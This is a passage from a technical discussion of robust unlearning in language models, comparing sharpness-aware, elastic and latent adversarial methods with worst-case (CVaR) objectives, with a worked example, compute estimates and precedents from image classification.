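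Other groups had trouble getting SAM to work. *Unlearning That Lasts* reports that a small search over settings was not enough to make NPO with SAM work, and that SAM's extra steps take a lot of compute. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, a model trained with the same combination lost nearly all its knowledge of the retain set on the Harry Potter task after enough training steps. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a model that has lost its general ability is not meaningfully robust, even if it relearns very little.

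Flatness may not always be the right aim either. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) got their best results on image classifiers by splitting the model in two. They trained one part on the retained images with SAM and made the forget loss sharper in the other. They wanted to erase individual memorised images, which is a different goal from keeping a body of knowledge out of a language model.

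### Elastic Robust Unlearning

Sui, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Robust Unlearning of Specific Knowledge in Large Language Models*, use a fixed perturbation instead of searching for the worst one. Earlier research found that a model's ability to recognise harmful requests depends largely on one direction in its hidden states. Elastic Robust Unlearning (ERU) removes this direction during training, as a stand-in for the worst attack, and trains the model to forget even with the direction removed. According to their slides, ERU's "elastic" forget loss blends NPO's loss, which compares the model with the original, and a loss that doesn't use the original model.

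On WMDP-Bio, ERU did 9% better than the next-best method and kept 83% of its performance after fine-tuning on 1,000 samples. Fan and colleagues' attack used only 60 samples, though the two papers' scores may not be comparable. A fixed perturbation should take less compute than a six-step search, but it represents only one kind of attack. Xiao, Xu and colleagues did not include ERU or Latent Adversarial Unlearning in their relearning test.

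### Why resisting perturbation is not enough

A model can resist perturbation on most facts but still retain one, or suppress every fact equally well until a small internal change makes them all recoverable. In the ten-question example, suppose the worst perturbation raises the probabilities of model A's nine forgotten answers from 0.02 to 0.03 and of its surviving answer from 0.90 to 0.95, and raises those of all model B's answers from 0.15 to 0.20. Suppose also that a third model, C, gives every answer with probability 0.05, but a perturbation raises each to 0.60.

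| Objective | Model A | Model B | Model C | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.108 | 0.15 | 0.05 | C |
| Worst example | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.05 | C |
| Mean under perturbation | 0.122 | 0.20 | 0.60 | A |
| Worst example under perturbation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.60 | B |

The Latent Adversarial Unlearning objective, in the third row, ranks the model that still answers one question almost perfectly higher. A worst-case objective over examples, such as BalDRO's, ranks the model whose knowledge is merely suppressed higher. Only the objective in the last row avoids both failures. Yuan and colleagues report only averages, so we can't tell from their results whether AdvNPO leaves a fact intact.

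### Combining the two

The combined objective is a tail over examples of a maximum over perturbations:

minimise CVaR over examples of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ κ of forget loss(h + δ)]

Each example has its own δ and no weight is negative, so the best perturbation for an example does not depend on its weight. A program can therefore run the inner search first, then sort or reweight the resulting losses exactly as BalDRO does.

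With SAM, the two parts interact because all examples share one δ. In an average over 200 examples, a suppressed fact contributes only 1/200 of the gradient that sets the direction of δ, so the perturbation hardly tests it. Computing the example weights first and then perturbing along the weighted gradient would help only if the weights reflected suppression, for example if they were computed from losses at a previous perturbed step.

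Nearly all the extra computation comes from the perturbations, and almost none from sorting the losses. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation and a full backward pass takes two, an ordinary forget update takes three units per example. In a 32-layer model perturbed at layer 4, each inner step runs forward and back through 28 layers without computing weight gradients, which takes about 1.75 units. Six inner steps and the final update then take about 13.5 units, or 4.5 times the ordinary amount. With an equally large retain batch, the whole training step takes about 2.75 times as long, compared with 1.5 times for SAM.

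Training on the tail of the whole forget set takes more computation than training on the tail of each batch. Finding the perturbed losses of 200 questions would take about ten times as much computation as updating the model on a batch of 16. Searching only among the questions with the highest plain losses would miss suppressed answers, which have low plain losses. The threshold formula for CVaR avoids the full pass over the forget set.

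Nobody appears to have tried this combination on a language model. Shao and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that even DRO alone had not yet been explored for unlearning in these models. The method in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* guards against changes to both hidden states and weights, but it averages over the forget set.

Closer precedents come from image classification. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher, 2023) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against small adversarial changes to each image while giving more weight to the classes that did worst. Accuracy under attack rose from 23.5% to 32.0% on the worst class and fell from 51.4% to 50.1% on average, with negligible extra computation. Reweighting individual images instead of classes left worst-class accuracy at 23.7%. This further supports grouping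 forget questions by topic.

*Robust Generalization against Photon-Limited Corruptions via Worst-Case Sharpness Minimization* (2023) combined group DRO with SAM for corrupted images, and found that the two together generalised better than either alone. Its objective amounts to the worst group's expected loss at the perturbed weights, according to *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Loss Concentration* (2024). This is the weight-space version of the combination described here.

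In unlearning, unlike in these image tasks, a large enough δ can make a model produce an answer it never knew, because the inner search optimises δ for that exact answer. A tail objective would then give the most weight to the answers that are easiest to force, such as short or common words. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) suggests a milder inner step, which averages the loss over the worst fraction of random perturbations and is less likely to insert a specific answer. A developer could also run the same search on a model trained on filtered data and count only how much higher the unlearned model's perturbed loss is.
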